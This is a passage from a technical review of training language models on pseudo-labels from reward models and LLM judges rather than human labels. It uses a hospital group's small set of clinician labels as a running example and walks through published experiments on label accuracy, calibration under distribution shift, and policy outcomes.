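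The results also show that double-dipping limits the gain from DeDPO. When the image generator labelled its own training pairs, simple mixing scored 21.79 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was better than with Qwen's labels. DeDPO raised the score only to 21.84.

A small human-labelled set can also make the correction noisy. With 400 human labels and 20,000 other pairs, each disagreement between a clinician and the reward model counts 51 times as much as an ordinary pseudo-label. Suppose 100 of the clinicians' comparisons involve a better, shorter draft. Their verdicts alone estimate the preference rate with a standard error of about 0.03, compared with about 0.05 for the corrected estimate. The group would do better to ignore the pseudo-labels on pairs where they are mostly wrong. The paper does not claim that the correction is always harmless with limited data.

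To use DeDPO, the hospital group would have to split its 400 verdicts, fitting the reward model on some and estimating the model's bias with the rest. Each step would then have less data. A judge that wasn't trained on any of the verdicts might be a better source of pseudo-labels, because the group could then use all 400 to estimate the judge's bias.

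## Do the scores stay accurate on tasks unlike the labelled ones?

The hospital group can test its reward model on held-out comparisons, but these come from the same batch as the training comparisons. The 20,000 unlabelled questions may cover different subjects than that batch, be harder, or have drafts written by a different model.

### What held-out pairs leave out

Write $a_k$ for the reward model's accuracy on tasks of kind $k$, $w_k$ for that kind's share of the labelled tasks, and $v_k$ for its share of the unlabelled ones. Then

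$$\text{held-out accuracy} = \sum_k w_k a_k, \qquad \text{pseudo-label accuracy} = \sum_k v_k a_k$$

Suppose the reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly on questions about adults' medicines and 60% on questions about children's medicines. If 5% of the labelled questions are about children's medicines, the model's accuracy on held-out labelled pairs is 79%. If 40% of the unlabelled questions are about children's medicines, only 72% of the pseudo-labels are right.

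The group could correct for this by reweighting, but 100 held-out pairs would include only about five on children's medicines, too few to estimate $a_k$. If there were none, the held-out pairs would contain no information about $a_k$. They would also contain no information about accuracy on the questions the clinicians found hardest to judge, if the clinicians skipped those, or on drafts by other models, if last year's model wrote all the labelled drafts.

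### A different subject

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured what happens to a judge's probabilities when the subject changes. Their judge, built on a language model with 27 billion parameters, reads a problem and one answer and returns the probability $p$ that the answer is correct. They calibrated it with the formula

$$r = \sigma\big(a \log\tfrac{p}{1-p} + b\big)$$

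and fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 answers to maths problems, with gold labels from the known solutions. The fit gave $a = 1.04$ and $b = -0.56$, which lowers a raw probability of 0.90 to about 0.85. They then applied the same two numbers to four other subjects. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the judge's probability and the share of answers that were correct.

| Subject | Calibration error (points) | Correct among answers with a raw probability above 0.9 |
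|---|---|---|
| Maths (used for the fit) | 4.8 | 87% |
| College exam questions | 7.4 | 94% |
| Following precise instructions | 7.5 | 91% |
| Graduate science | 8.8 | 76% |
| Short programs | 14.2 | 74% |

The maths calibration reduced the error on all four other subjects, so some of it transfers. But it increased the error on all four for a more conventional judge, which used the same underlying model but took its probability from the model's prediction of the next word.

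The failures on code and graduate science are more worrying. If a developer kept only answers scored above 0.9, about a quarter of the labels would be wrong, far more than those scores imply. Agnihotri and Kapoor think the errors come from limits on what the judge can detect, since a model that reads a program without running it can miss the unusual input that makes it fail. Refitting $a$ and $b$ on 100 labelled programs reduced the calibration error from 14.2 points to 9.0, but it can't help the judge find the bugs, because the formula never changes the order of two answers when $a$ is positive.

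For the hospital group, this suggests labelling some examples from each main subject. A hundred labels spread across the topics missing from the first 400 would probably reveal more than another hundred on adults' medicines.

### Drafts from a different model

Answers from stronger models can be harder to judge. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models answered about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged samples of one another's answers as correct or incorrect without seeing the known solutions. When the answers came from stronger models, the judges caught substantially fewer of the mistakes and were only slightly better at recognising correct answers.

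A weak model's mistakes are often obvious, while a strong model's usually lie in a single step that looks plausible. If the clinicians labelled drafts from a weak model, the reward model may have learned to spot missing sentences and muddled advice. A stronger model rarely makes those mistakes, and the labelled pairs hardly cover the ones it still makes, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise excellent reply. Held-out accuracy on the old drafts would then overstate how accurately the reward model scores the stronger model's replies.

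The scores can remain usable when a different model writes the answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their judge on answers from four older models and then used it on Qwen3-1.7B. Its calibration error on 25,600 of Qwen's maths answers was 7.4 points, compared with 14.1 for the conventional judge. Training also changes the policy that writes the drafts, so the judge is scoring a changing model even when the developers never switch to another one.

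### Labelling with the answers hidden

In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment on labelling without known outcomes. They first built a benchmark of 3,740 answers to roughly 200 difficult maths problems, many from the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. Five reasoning models wrote the answers, half of which are correct, so a judge that guesses scores 50%. The gold labels came from comparing each answer with the known solution. A program compared the answers to the AIME problems. Language models compared the rest, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed.

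They then used seven judges to produce training data:

1. Take maths problems from a public training set and hide the known answers.
2. Sample four solutions to each problem from the policy.
3. Have one judge mark each solution as correct or incorrect.
4. Pair solutions marked correct with solutions marked incorrect. Two of each give two pairs, three against one gives a single pair, and a unanimous verdict gives none.
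5. Train the policy on the pairs with DPO, then test it on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 32 attempts at each.

They repeated this for each judge and for two policies, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. More accurate judges consistently produced better policies. Less accurate judges, including existing reward models and language models that judge without long reasoning, gave limited improvement.

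The best judge was the team's own Libra-RM-32B-MATH, with 81.7% accuracy on the benchmark. Its labels produced these changes in the percentage of attempts that were correct:

| Policy and test | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 55.5 | 57.7 |
| Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 39.2 | 43.3 |
| Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | 30.7 | 35.4 |

Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.1 points amounts to solving about 1.2 more problems. The 32 attempts reduce the effect of luck on each problem's score, but they don't make 30 problems representative of mathematics.

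A judge's accuracy strongly affects how many pairs are in the right order. Suppose half of the sampled solutions are correct and a judge with accuracy $a$ makes independent mistakes, equally often on correct and incorrect solutions. A pair then has the right order with probability $a^2$ and the reverse order with probability $(1-a)^2$. In the remaining pairs, both solutions are correct or both are wrong. The table applies this calculation to five of the seven judges.

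| Judge | Accuracy | Right order | Reversed | No real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 55.1% | 30% | 20% | 49% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 57.7% | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 66.6% | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.7% | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Libra-RM-32B-MATH | 81.7% | 67% | 3% | 30% |

Raising accuracy from 55.1% to 81.7% increases the ratio of correctly ordered pairs to reversed ones from about 1.5 to about 20. Even the best judge's data would contain many pairs with no real difference, but these are less harmful than reversals because they don't consistently favour wrong answers.

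The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of accuracy. The stronger judges also reason before giving a verdict, and may make different kinds of mistakes as well as fewer. The scalar reward models were at a disadvantage because Zhou, Li and colleagues turned their scores into verdicts using the same cutoff for every problem. Bradley-Terry scores aren't comparable across problems, so these models might have done better if they only had to rank the four solutions to each problem.

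Libra-RM also had far more than a small labelled set, since its training included about 56,000 judging examples. The team made these by sampling answers to maths problems with known solutions and recording whether each answer was correct. The experiment therefore tests a maths judge on new maths problems and on answers from other models, but not on a new subject.

Some of the judge's accuracy came from an instruction to write its own solution before looking for mistakes. With this prompt, an untrained Qwen3-32B rejected 68.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 56.1% under another team's prompt. It accepted about 88% of the correct ones with either prompt. The hospital group could also try having a judge draft its own reply to the patient before looking for mistakes in the reply it is scoring.

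### Why hidden answers make a good test

Hiding the known answers makes the judge score the problems as it would score unlabelled ones. The researchers can then use the answers to count the judge's mistakes and check whether the policy improved. If the problems had no known answers and the policy got worse, they couldn't tell whether the labels or the training method caused the decline.

The hospital group can test this with its own data by hiding all the clinicians' verdicts on one subject, fitting the reward model on the other subjects, and comparing the model's rankings with the hidden verdicts. Unlike a random held-out sample, this tests whether the model ranks accurately on a new subject.

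Problems with known answers may be unusually easy to judge. They tend to have short, definite solutions, and public problems may have appeared in the judge's pretraining data.

Zhou, Li and colleagues don't compare their results with a policy trained on the true answers, so it is unclear how much the judges' mistakes hurt performance. Agnihotri and Kapoor made that comparison when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 maths problems with reinforcement learning, using the judge's probability directly as the reward instead of making preference pairs. Accuracy on a standard test of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and training on the true answers gave 76.9%. Random rewards gave 72.8%, so the gain came from the information in the judge's probabilities.

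The result is impressive, but it comes from one training run per reward, and the authors work for the company that built the judge. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, so the policy may simply have been learning from a stronger model.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Harder tasks matter especially because people often lack labels for the tasks they find hard to judge. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed training a reward model on tasks people can judge reliably and using it on tasks they can't. They simulated this with MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained the reward model on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, then used it to score solutions at levels 4 and 5 without known answers. The model scored every step of a solution, since a hard problem may consist of steps that also occur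 in easy ones.

Sun and colleagues used the reward model to choose among solutions. They sampled many solutions to each problem and added up the scores of those that reached the same final answer. If six solutions give 12 with scores of 0.2 each, and four give 15 with scores of 0.7 each, the totals are 1.2 and 2.8, so 15 is chosen despite having fewer votes. This weighted vote beat a plain majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard problems. A 7-billion-parameter reward model could improve the choices of a 34-billion-parameter policy.

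The approach also worked for programming. A 34-billion-parameter reward model trained only on introductory problems chose one of 16 programs for each interview-level problem. The chosen programs passed every test on 10.7% of the problems, compared with 6.0% when the policy wrote a single program. On competition problems, the figure rose from 1% to 3%, or two more problems out of 100.

Training a policy on the scores was less successful. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. Its starting data were solutions written by ChatGPT, and its reward model learned from automatically generated step labels. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses scores directly.

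| Training | Easy problems solved (%) | Hard problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| DPO on easy problems | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| DPO on all problems, with known answers only for easy ones | 49.6 | 10.7 |
| DPO on all problems, with known answers for all | 47.9 | 12.2 |
| PPO on easy problems | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| PPO on all problems, with known answers only for easy ones | 53.8 | 16.0 |

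Most of the improvement was on easy problems. The best result on the test's 262 hard problems was 42 solved (16.0%), compared with 39 before this training. Adding hard problems to DPO training reduced the number solved to 28.

DPO also did badly when the hard problems had known answers, so the reward model's labels may not be the cause of that fall. A likely reason is that a policy that solves about one hard problem in seven seldom writes a correct solution to use as the preferred one. It is also unclear how the hard pairs were chosen. The paper requires the scores of the two solutions in a pair to differ by more than 1. Each score is the reward model's rating, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. Without known answers, the difference could never exceed 1, so that rule would have produced no hard pairs.

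A second set of runs used a reward model trained on human step labels. PPO training on all problems raised accuracy on hard problems from 12.2% to 14.9%, while training on easy problems alone raised it to 14.1%. The difference is about two more hard problems solved, so including the hard problems in training contributed very little.

### What later studies found about difficulty

Later studies of policies rather than reward models give mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on small graph problems improved on larger ones with every method except plain imitation, although accuracy still fell as the graphs grew. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only limited transfer between easy and hard data in either direction, and concluded that training on just one of them is not enough. Neither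 result contradicts Sun and colleagues' claim that judging transfers better than solving.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judges accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, while their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend. They also checked the judges' written reasoning for mistakes in solving the problem. A judge that works out the wrong answer will reject the right one.

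A stronger judge doesn't necessarily fix this. On problems of medium difficulty, judges did steadily better the more able they were to solve the problems themselves. On the hardest problems, a strong judge such as GPT-4o sometimes helped no more than a much smaller one.

This means the rare correct solution to a hard problem may become the rejected output in a preference pair. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, when exactly one of eight answers was correct, their judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time. That is far better than the 12.5% expected by chance, but if the best-scoring answer were paired with the worst, the preferred answer would still be wrong in about 41% of those cases. If all eight answers are wrong, the preferred answer is wrong in every possible pair.

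Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy only on the 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Its estimates were too high because it had been calibrated on labelled answers that were correct 36% of the time. The policy's test accuracy rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained on the true answers. That gap is within the noise of a single run, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower.

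The judge still ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 89% of the time on these problems. This kind of overconfidence would therefore cause more errors with a fixed cutoff than with a ranking, so the hospital group should be especially wary of using a 0.8 threshold on its hardest questions.

A problem can also be hard to check without being especially hard to solve, for example when its answer is a long formula that can be written in many equivalent ways. Maths reward models usually learn from answers that a program can check, but *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) tested one on these hard-to-check answers. It found that the reward model could generalise to them, but that neither the model nor a rule-based checker was sufficient alone, and proposed combining the two.

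*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a policy trained on hard-to-check problems, with a language-model judge that saw no reference answers, scored 43.41. One trained on easy-to-check problems with a rule-based checker scored 39.63. Training with a judge on the easy-to-check problems gave 41.18, so the change of problems and the change of reward source both seem to have helped. It may therefore be a mistake to discard tasks just because a program can't check them.

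### Majority votes among the model's own answers

A policy can also label its own answers without a reward model. It answers the same question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Solutions that reach that answer are labelled preferred, and the others are labelled rejected.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a majority-vote label can be wrong. The policy's most likely answer may be wrong, or the sample may, by chance, have a different majority from the one that unlimited sampling would give. Taking more samples fixes only the second problem.

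To see why, suppose there are two possible answers and the policy gives the correct one with probability $\rho$. With $m$ samples, the probability $V$ that the sampled majority differs from the policy's true favourite satisfies

$$V \le \exp\!\big(-2m(\rho - \tfrac12)^2\big)$$

If $\rho = 0.6$, the majority vote is wrong about 12% of the time with 33 samples and about 2% with 101. If $\rho = 0.4$, it is wrong about 88% of the time with 33 samples and 98% with 101. Extra sampling therefore increases errors on questions where the policy favours the wrong answer. As the number of samples grows, the error rate over many questions approaches the share of such questions. When there are many possible answers, as in most maths problems, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered.

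The level of agreement therefore measures how stable a label is, not whether it is true. Wang, Wang and colleagues use it only as a measure of stability, in a version of DPO that makes smaller updates on questions where the vote is close. They trained five small models on the questions from six benchmarks, without the answers, and tested them on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 73.2% to 78.2% on the 500-problem maths test and from 11.1% to 23.5% on AIME 2024.

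The method matched or beat the best of three alternative methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, including two in which training collapsed under every method.

In one case, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on AIME 2025, where it initially got 0.8% of answers right, and nearly all the majority labels were wrong. During training, its answers became almost unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero. Someone without the true answers would have seen only the rising agreement and could have mistaken it for progress.

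A separate reward model has an advantage here because it can score a minority answer higher than the majority answer, as in the weighted vote above. This helps only if the reward model has learned something that the policy's most common answer doesn't already reflect. If both models have learned the same error, the reward model will give the majority's wrong answer a high score.

Majority voting is also of little use to the hospital group for whole replies, because two good replies to a patient rarely have the same wording and have no final answer to count. It could apply to narrow parts of a reply, such as whether to recommend urgent care. The clinicians would still have to check a sample of the unanimous cases as well as the close ones, since the votes can all agree on a wrong answer.

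### When nobody can find out the truth

In all of these experiments, the researchers could eventually compare the labels or the trained policy with known answers or test results. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that checkers that are accurate, inexpensive to run and hard to exploit exist today only in formal settings such as mathematical proofs, running programs and games. Elsewhere, people use human raters, reward models or language-model judges, all of which can fail when a policy trains hard enough against them.

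Outcomes that arrive later, such as an emergency visit, help only partly, because the hospital group sees them only for the reply the patient received and never learns what would have happened with the rejected draft. For a question such as whether a reply was suitably cautious, there may be no later event that settles it, and experienced clinicians may still disagree.

The group could measure how accuracy changes from easy to moderately hard questions and extrapolate to questions that nobody can judge. That assumes the trend continues and that those questions differ from the others only in difficulty. The experiments on hidden answers can't test either assumption, because they include only questions whose answers somebody knows.

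## How do language models trained on these labels compare with those trained on human labels?

With an unlimited budget, the hospital group could compare the two kinds of labels directly. Clinicians would label the same 20,000 pairs of drafts that the reward model labelled, and the developers would train one policy on each set of labels. Other clinicians would then compare the two policies' replies without knowing which policy wrote which. Published studies rarely come close to this design, and most change something else along with the labels.

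### What a clean comparison needs

For a fair comparison between reward-model labels and human labels, both policies should train on the same tasks, the same outputs and the same number of labels. If the tasks differ, one policy may do better only because it saw more varied questions. The outputs should match because a policy learns something different from labels on outputs it might have written itself than from labels on another model's outputs. The judge should be independent of the reward model, because a policy that has learned the reward model's mistakes will look good to a judge that shares them.

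Human labels can be collected in very different ways. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes a dataset in which three to five people judged each pair, with instructions to check, for example, whether code had enough comments. Other datasets have a single verdict per pair. If each rater is right 75% of the time and makes independent mistakes, a majority of three is right about 84% of the time. Pseudo-labels that are as accurate as single verdicts could therefore be clearly worse than a panel's labels.

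Human raters sometimes see no difference between two responses. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, a dataset with four verdicts per pair, two from people with a relevant graduate degree and two from crowdworkers. About 26% of the verdicts were ties. If those raters had been forced to pick a winner, their choices would have been close to random, and even a perfect reward model would have disagreed with about 13% of all labels.

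### Half the human labels, plus pseudo-labels

Pace and colleagues tested whether pseudo-labels can replace extra human labels. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on half of the human comparisons, a second on all of them, and a third on the first half plus an equal share of West-of-N pairs. They built these pairs from the prompts in the other half, so the second and third models were trained on the same prompts.

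The table shows the results for Reddit summaries. The win rates are against a summary from the policy before preference training. The trained judge is the smaller model fitted to a separate set of human comparisons.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Best of 64: trained judge | Best of 64: GPT-4 | After reinforcement learning: trained judge | After reinforcement learning: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
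| Half the human labels | 70.9 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| All the human labels | 71.6 | 89.7 | 73.7 | 83.2 | 70.6 |
| Half, plus West-of-N | 72.5 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 85.1 | 70.9 |

Models trained on the pseudo-labels did at least as well on every measure as those trained on the extra human labels, but most of the differences are too small to rely on. With about 1,000 posts behind each win rate, sampling alone gives a standard error of 1 to 1.4 points. The paper also lists the half-data model's best-of-64 win rate as 85.2% in one table and 86.1% in two others. The safest conclusion is that the two kinds of label were about equally useful.

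Pace and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the policies directly on 1,000 posts, counting a draw whenever the result changed with the order of the summaries. The West-of-N policy did better than the policy trained with all the human labels.

For dialogue, they measured only the reward models and their picks. The win rates below are GPT-4's verdicts on the best of 64 replies.

| Training data | Helpfulness: accuracy | Helpfulness: win rate | Harmlessness: accuracy | Harmlessness: win rate |
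|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 65.5 | 77.5 | 70.2 | 72.3 |
| All the human labels | 66.1 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 82.7 |
| Half, plus West-of-N | 66.7 | 80.9 | 72.3 | 81.8 |

The harmlessness result is the most convincing because the extra human labels made a large difference there, raising the win rate by 10.4 points. The pseudo-labels raised it by 9.5 points.

Neither judge supplied any training labels, so the comparison meets the independence requirement. However, no people rated the final outputs, and the trained judge is a rough substitute. It agreed with human verdicts about 71% of the time on summaries and 65% on helpfulness. The experiment also started with half of the summarisation dataset, about 32,000 human comparisons, which is 80 times the hospital group's 400. The gains from West-of-N were smaller when the base model was less accurate.

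### Whose outputs the labels covered

The comparison does not meet the requirement that both reward models learn from the same outputs. The extra human labels covered summaries from other models, which the policy was very unlikely to write. The pseudo-labels covered the policy's own summaries, which it was orders of magnitude more likely to write and which a reward model has to score during reinforcement learning. Pace and colleagues give this difference as a likely reason why the extra human labels helped less, so the smaller benefit may not mean that people judged the summaries poorly.

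A second round of West-of-N supports this explanation. Pace and colleagues sampled new summaries from the policy after reinforcement learning and trained the reward model again. Its accuracy on the human labels fell from 72.5% to 71.5%, but the win rate of the summaries it picked, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 75.0% to 80.8%.

On-policy outputs can't be the whole explanation, though, because naive self-training also used the policy's own summaries and didn't help. The best-against-worst pairs also had a much clearer difference in quality than the pairs people labelled, which were whatever pairs the dataset contained.

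The models also differed in design. The model that chose the West-of-N pairs compared two responses at a time, whereas the reward model trained on all the human labels scored each response separately. On summaries and helpfulness, though not on harmlessness, the pairwise model trained on half the labels was more accurate than the scoring model trained on all of them. Some of the apparent value of the pseudo-labels may therefore come from using a better model to choose the pairs, and the all-human side of the experiment could have used that kind of model too.

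People would have to label the policy's own best and worst summaries to separate these explanations, and Pace and colleagues didn't include that test. Their result shows that pseudo-labels on the policy's own outputs can be as useful as the same number of human labels on other models' outputs, but not that the reward model judges as well as a person. The result also gives the hospital group a reason to have clinicians compare the current policy's drafts if they ever label more pairs.

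### The same pairs, labelled by people and by a model

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) came much closer to the ideal experiment. They took existing human comparisons of summaries and dialogue and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label the same pairs. They ran the model on each pair in both orders and averaged the two results to reduce its bias towards one position. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels, trained a policy against each reward model with reinforcement learning, and asked people to rank the policies' outputs.

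| Comparison, judged by people | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels against no preference training | 73% | 64% |
| PaLM 2's labels against no preference training | 71% | 63% |
| PaLM 2's labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between the two kinds of label is statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, people rated each reply separately and judged 88% harmless when the policy had learned from PaLM 2's labels, 76% when it had learned from human labels, and 64% before either kind of training. But a policy that refused every request would score close to 100%, so the higher rate doesn't show that the replies were better overall.

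This experiment meets all four requirements. Its main limitation is that PaLM 2 was a prompted judge rather than a reward model fitted to a small labelled set. It also relied indirectly on human labels, because Lee, Phatale and colleagues chose the best prompt for each task by checking agreement with people on 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons. With 400 comparisons, an agreement rate near 75% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the hospital group could reject a bad prompt but would struggle to choose between two good ones.

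PaLM 2 Large was also much bigger than the policy. When a model the same size as the policy labelled the summaries, people still preferred the trained policy to the untrained one 68% of the time. When that smaller model instead scored outputs directly during reinforcement learning, people preferred the resulting policy to the one trained through a reward model 60% of the time. The reward model learns from outputs of the initial policy, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes.

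Training on either kind of label made the policies write more. After correcting for length, Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that both policies still beat the untrained one. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor model labels produced a meaningful improvement after this correction. Two sets of labels can therefore score equally well in a comparison because training on either does little except make the policy write more.

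The West-of-N experiments also compared human and model labels on the same pairs, with a very different result. As a baseline, Pace and colleagues had PaLM 2 Bison label response pairs from the human datasets and added those labels to the human half. For harmlessness, this lowered the win rate of the reward model's picks, as judged by GPT-4, from 72.3% with the human half alone to 67.2%, whereas adding human labels for the rest raised it to 82.7%. Pace and colleagues suggest that PaLM 2 could not always recognise harmful content as well as people.

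On summaries, PaLM 2 Bison's labels were closer to the human ones. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, reward models trained on PaLM 2 Bison's labels picked summaries that won 74.3% of the time, against 73.7% for those trained on human labels. After reinforcement learning, the win rates were 68.8% with PaLM 2 Bison's labels and 70.6% with human labels.

The two studies disagree sharply about harmlessness, and the reason is unclear. Both used Anthropic's human comparisons and a model from the PaLM 2 family, but the versions, prompts and judges differed. A group that reads about a successful prompted judge should still test its own judge on its own task.

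There is little evidence for mixing human and model labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that combining them was no better than using human labels alone, although they think other ways of combining them might work. DeDPO's corrected mixture came closer to matching a full set of human labels, but only for image generators. Neither study tested the hybrid that would probably suit the hospital group best, in which clinicians label only the pairs that are difficult for the reward model.

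### Comparisons with GPT-4's labels

GPT-4 produced the original UltraFeedback labels, so any study that treats them as human is comparing pseudo-labels with GPT-4's labels. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) correctly attributes them to GPT-4, and its experiment is useful because it compares several sources of labels on the same policy.

Their system, RewardAgent, starts with the score from ArmoRM, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, and adds the results of separate checks:

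$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is ArmoRM's score, each $a_i$ is the result of one check, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that a language model selects for the task. All the weights were 1 in the experiments.

One check measures factual accuracy. It finds the claims on which two responses differ, gathers evidence about them from a search engine or a language model's own knowledge, and scores each response on that evidence. The other check measures how well a response follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. A language model turns each requirement into a short Python program, and the score is the share of requirements the response meets.

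Peng and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with DPO on two kinds of responses. The first came from UltraFeedback, which has four responses per instruction, written by various other models. The second were on-policy: they sampled eight responses from Zephyr itself for each of 20,000 UltraFeedback instructions. In both cases, they used ArmoRM or RewardAgent to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each instruction. TriviaQA tests factual recall, while IFEval and CELLO test instruction following.

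| Outputs and labels | TriviaQA | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 54.8 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| Other models' outputs, GPT-4's labels | 54.0 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 6.0 |
| Other models' outputs, ArmoRM's labels | 52.5 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| Other models' outputs, RewardAgent's labels | 55.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
| Zephyr's outputs, ArmoRM's labels | 51.6 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
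| Zephyr's outputs, RewardAgent's labels | 55.3 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

When the outputs came from Zephyr itself, models trained on RewardAgent's labels scored higher than those trained on the original UltraFeedback labels on all seven of the paper's benchmarks, including three not shown here. Peng and colleagues describe the advantage over GPT-4's labels as consistent, but when the outputs were UltraFeedback's own, training on RewardAgent's labels gave lower scores on CELLO and MT-Bench.

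Training on ArmoRM's labels for Zephyr's outputs raised the MT-Bench score from 5.2 to 6.0 but lowered factual recall from 54.8% to 51.6%, a loss that a general quality score would not show. Training on RewardAgent's labels did not lower factual recall. The drop with ArmoRM's labels fits its results on the harder chat pairs in RM-Bench, where it chose the right response only 34.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Peng and colleagues attribute such failures to a preference for long, detailed replies over accurate ones.

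These results also show that on-policy outputs are not always better. With ArmoRM as the labeller, switching from other models' outputs to Zephyr's own lowered the IFEval score from 58.6% to 52.7%. With RewardAgent, the same switch lowered the IFEval score slightly but raised the CELLO score by 5.6 points. The other models' outputs may have contained good responses that Zephyr couldn't yet produce, and a weak labeller may have detected few useful differences among Zephyr's own.

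The benchmarks have known answers or fixed rules, so they are mostly independent of the reward models. But IFEval tests the same kind of measurable requirement that RewardAgent checks, so an improvement on it is not surprising.

None of these policies was trained on human labels of the same responses, so the experiment can show only that training on RewardAgent's labels can work better than training on GPT-4's. GPT-4's labels may differ greatly from human ones, as one estimate puts its agreement with human annotators at around 65%.

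### Is scoring necessary at all?

If one model usually writes better answers than another, developers could label its answers as preferred without using a reward model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 265,000 prompts, without scoring any responses. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote the preferred response to each prompt, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected one.

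They used these pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it on the original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0, although the responses in that data came from much stronger models and GPT-4o rated them at a cost of about $10,000. The larger Qwen model averaged only 57.5 on the same benchmarks, and the smaller one 45.8.

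Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs, which tests whether scoring improves on the size rule. The new labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and a model trained on the new labels averaged 62.9. Changing nearly a fifth of the labels made little difference overall.

The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on one test than the policy trained on the size rule's labels, probably because GPT-4o favours long responses. The size rule, which prefers the larger Qwen model's response, had no such bias, since those responses were slightly shorter on average. But the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, at 62.4 against 57.7. Scoring with GPT-4o may therefore be worth paying for if truthfulness matters more than the average score.

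### Why a weak pair can improve a stronger model

Imitating a weaker model pulls the policy down toward that model's level, but DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so it can improve the policy even when both responses are worse than its own. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy goal, increasing the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 headings. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while training it to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1. Training it to prefer two over three lowered the average to 1.1.

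The policy had learned to add more headings rather than to use three, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. The same could happen with a useful feature. If clinicians slightly prefer replies with one more warning, DPO might teach the policy to fill its replies with warnings.

Geng and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical case. Inputs $x$ are random vectors, and the correct label is 1 if $\theta^* \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Two teachers guess the label, with $y_c$ from the more accurate teacher and $y_r$ from the less accurate one. Training a student to prefer $y_c$ to $y_r$ moves its parameters in the direction $(y_c - y_r)x$. This is zero whenever the teachers agree. Averaged over all inputs, it becomes

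$$\mathbb{E}[(y_c-y_r)x] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(u_c - u_r)$$

where $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the teachers' parameter vectors, scaled to length one. Write $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles between those vectors and $\theta^*$. A more accurate teacher has a larger cosine. The part of the update that points towards the truth is proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive even if both teachers are worse than the student.

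The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. Let $\alpha_0$ be the student's cosine, and let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three unit vectors at right angles to $\theta^*$. The first steps of training improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e_0\cdot(e_c-e_r)$$

The right-hand side is close to zero when there are thousands of parameters and the errors are unrelated. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for a student that is 80% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% will help once there are more than 2,000 parameters.

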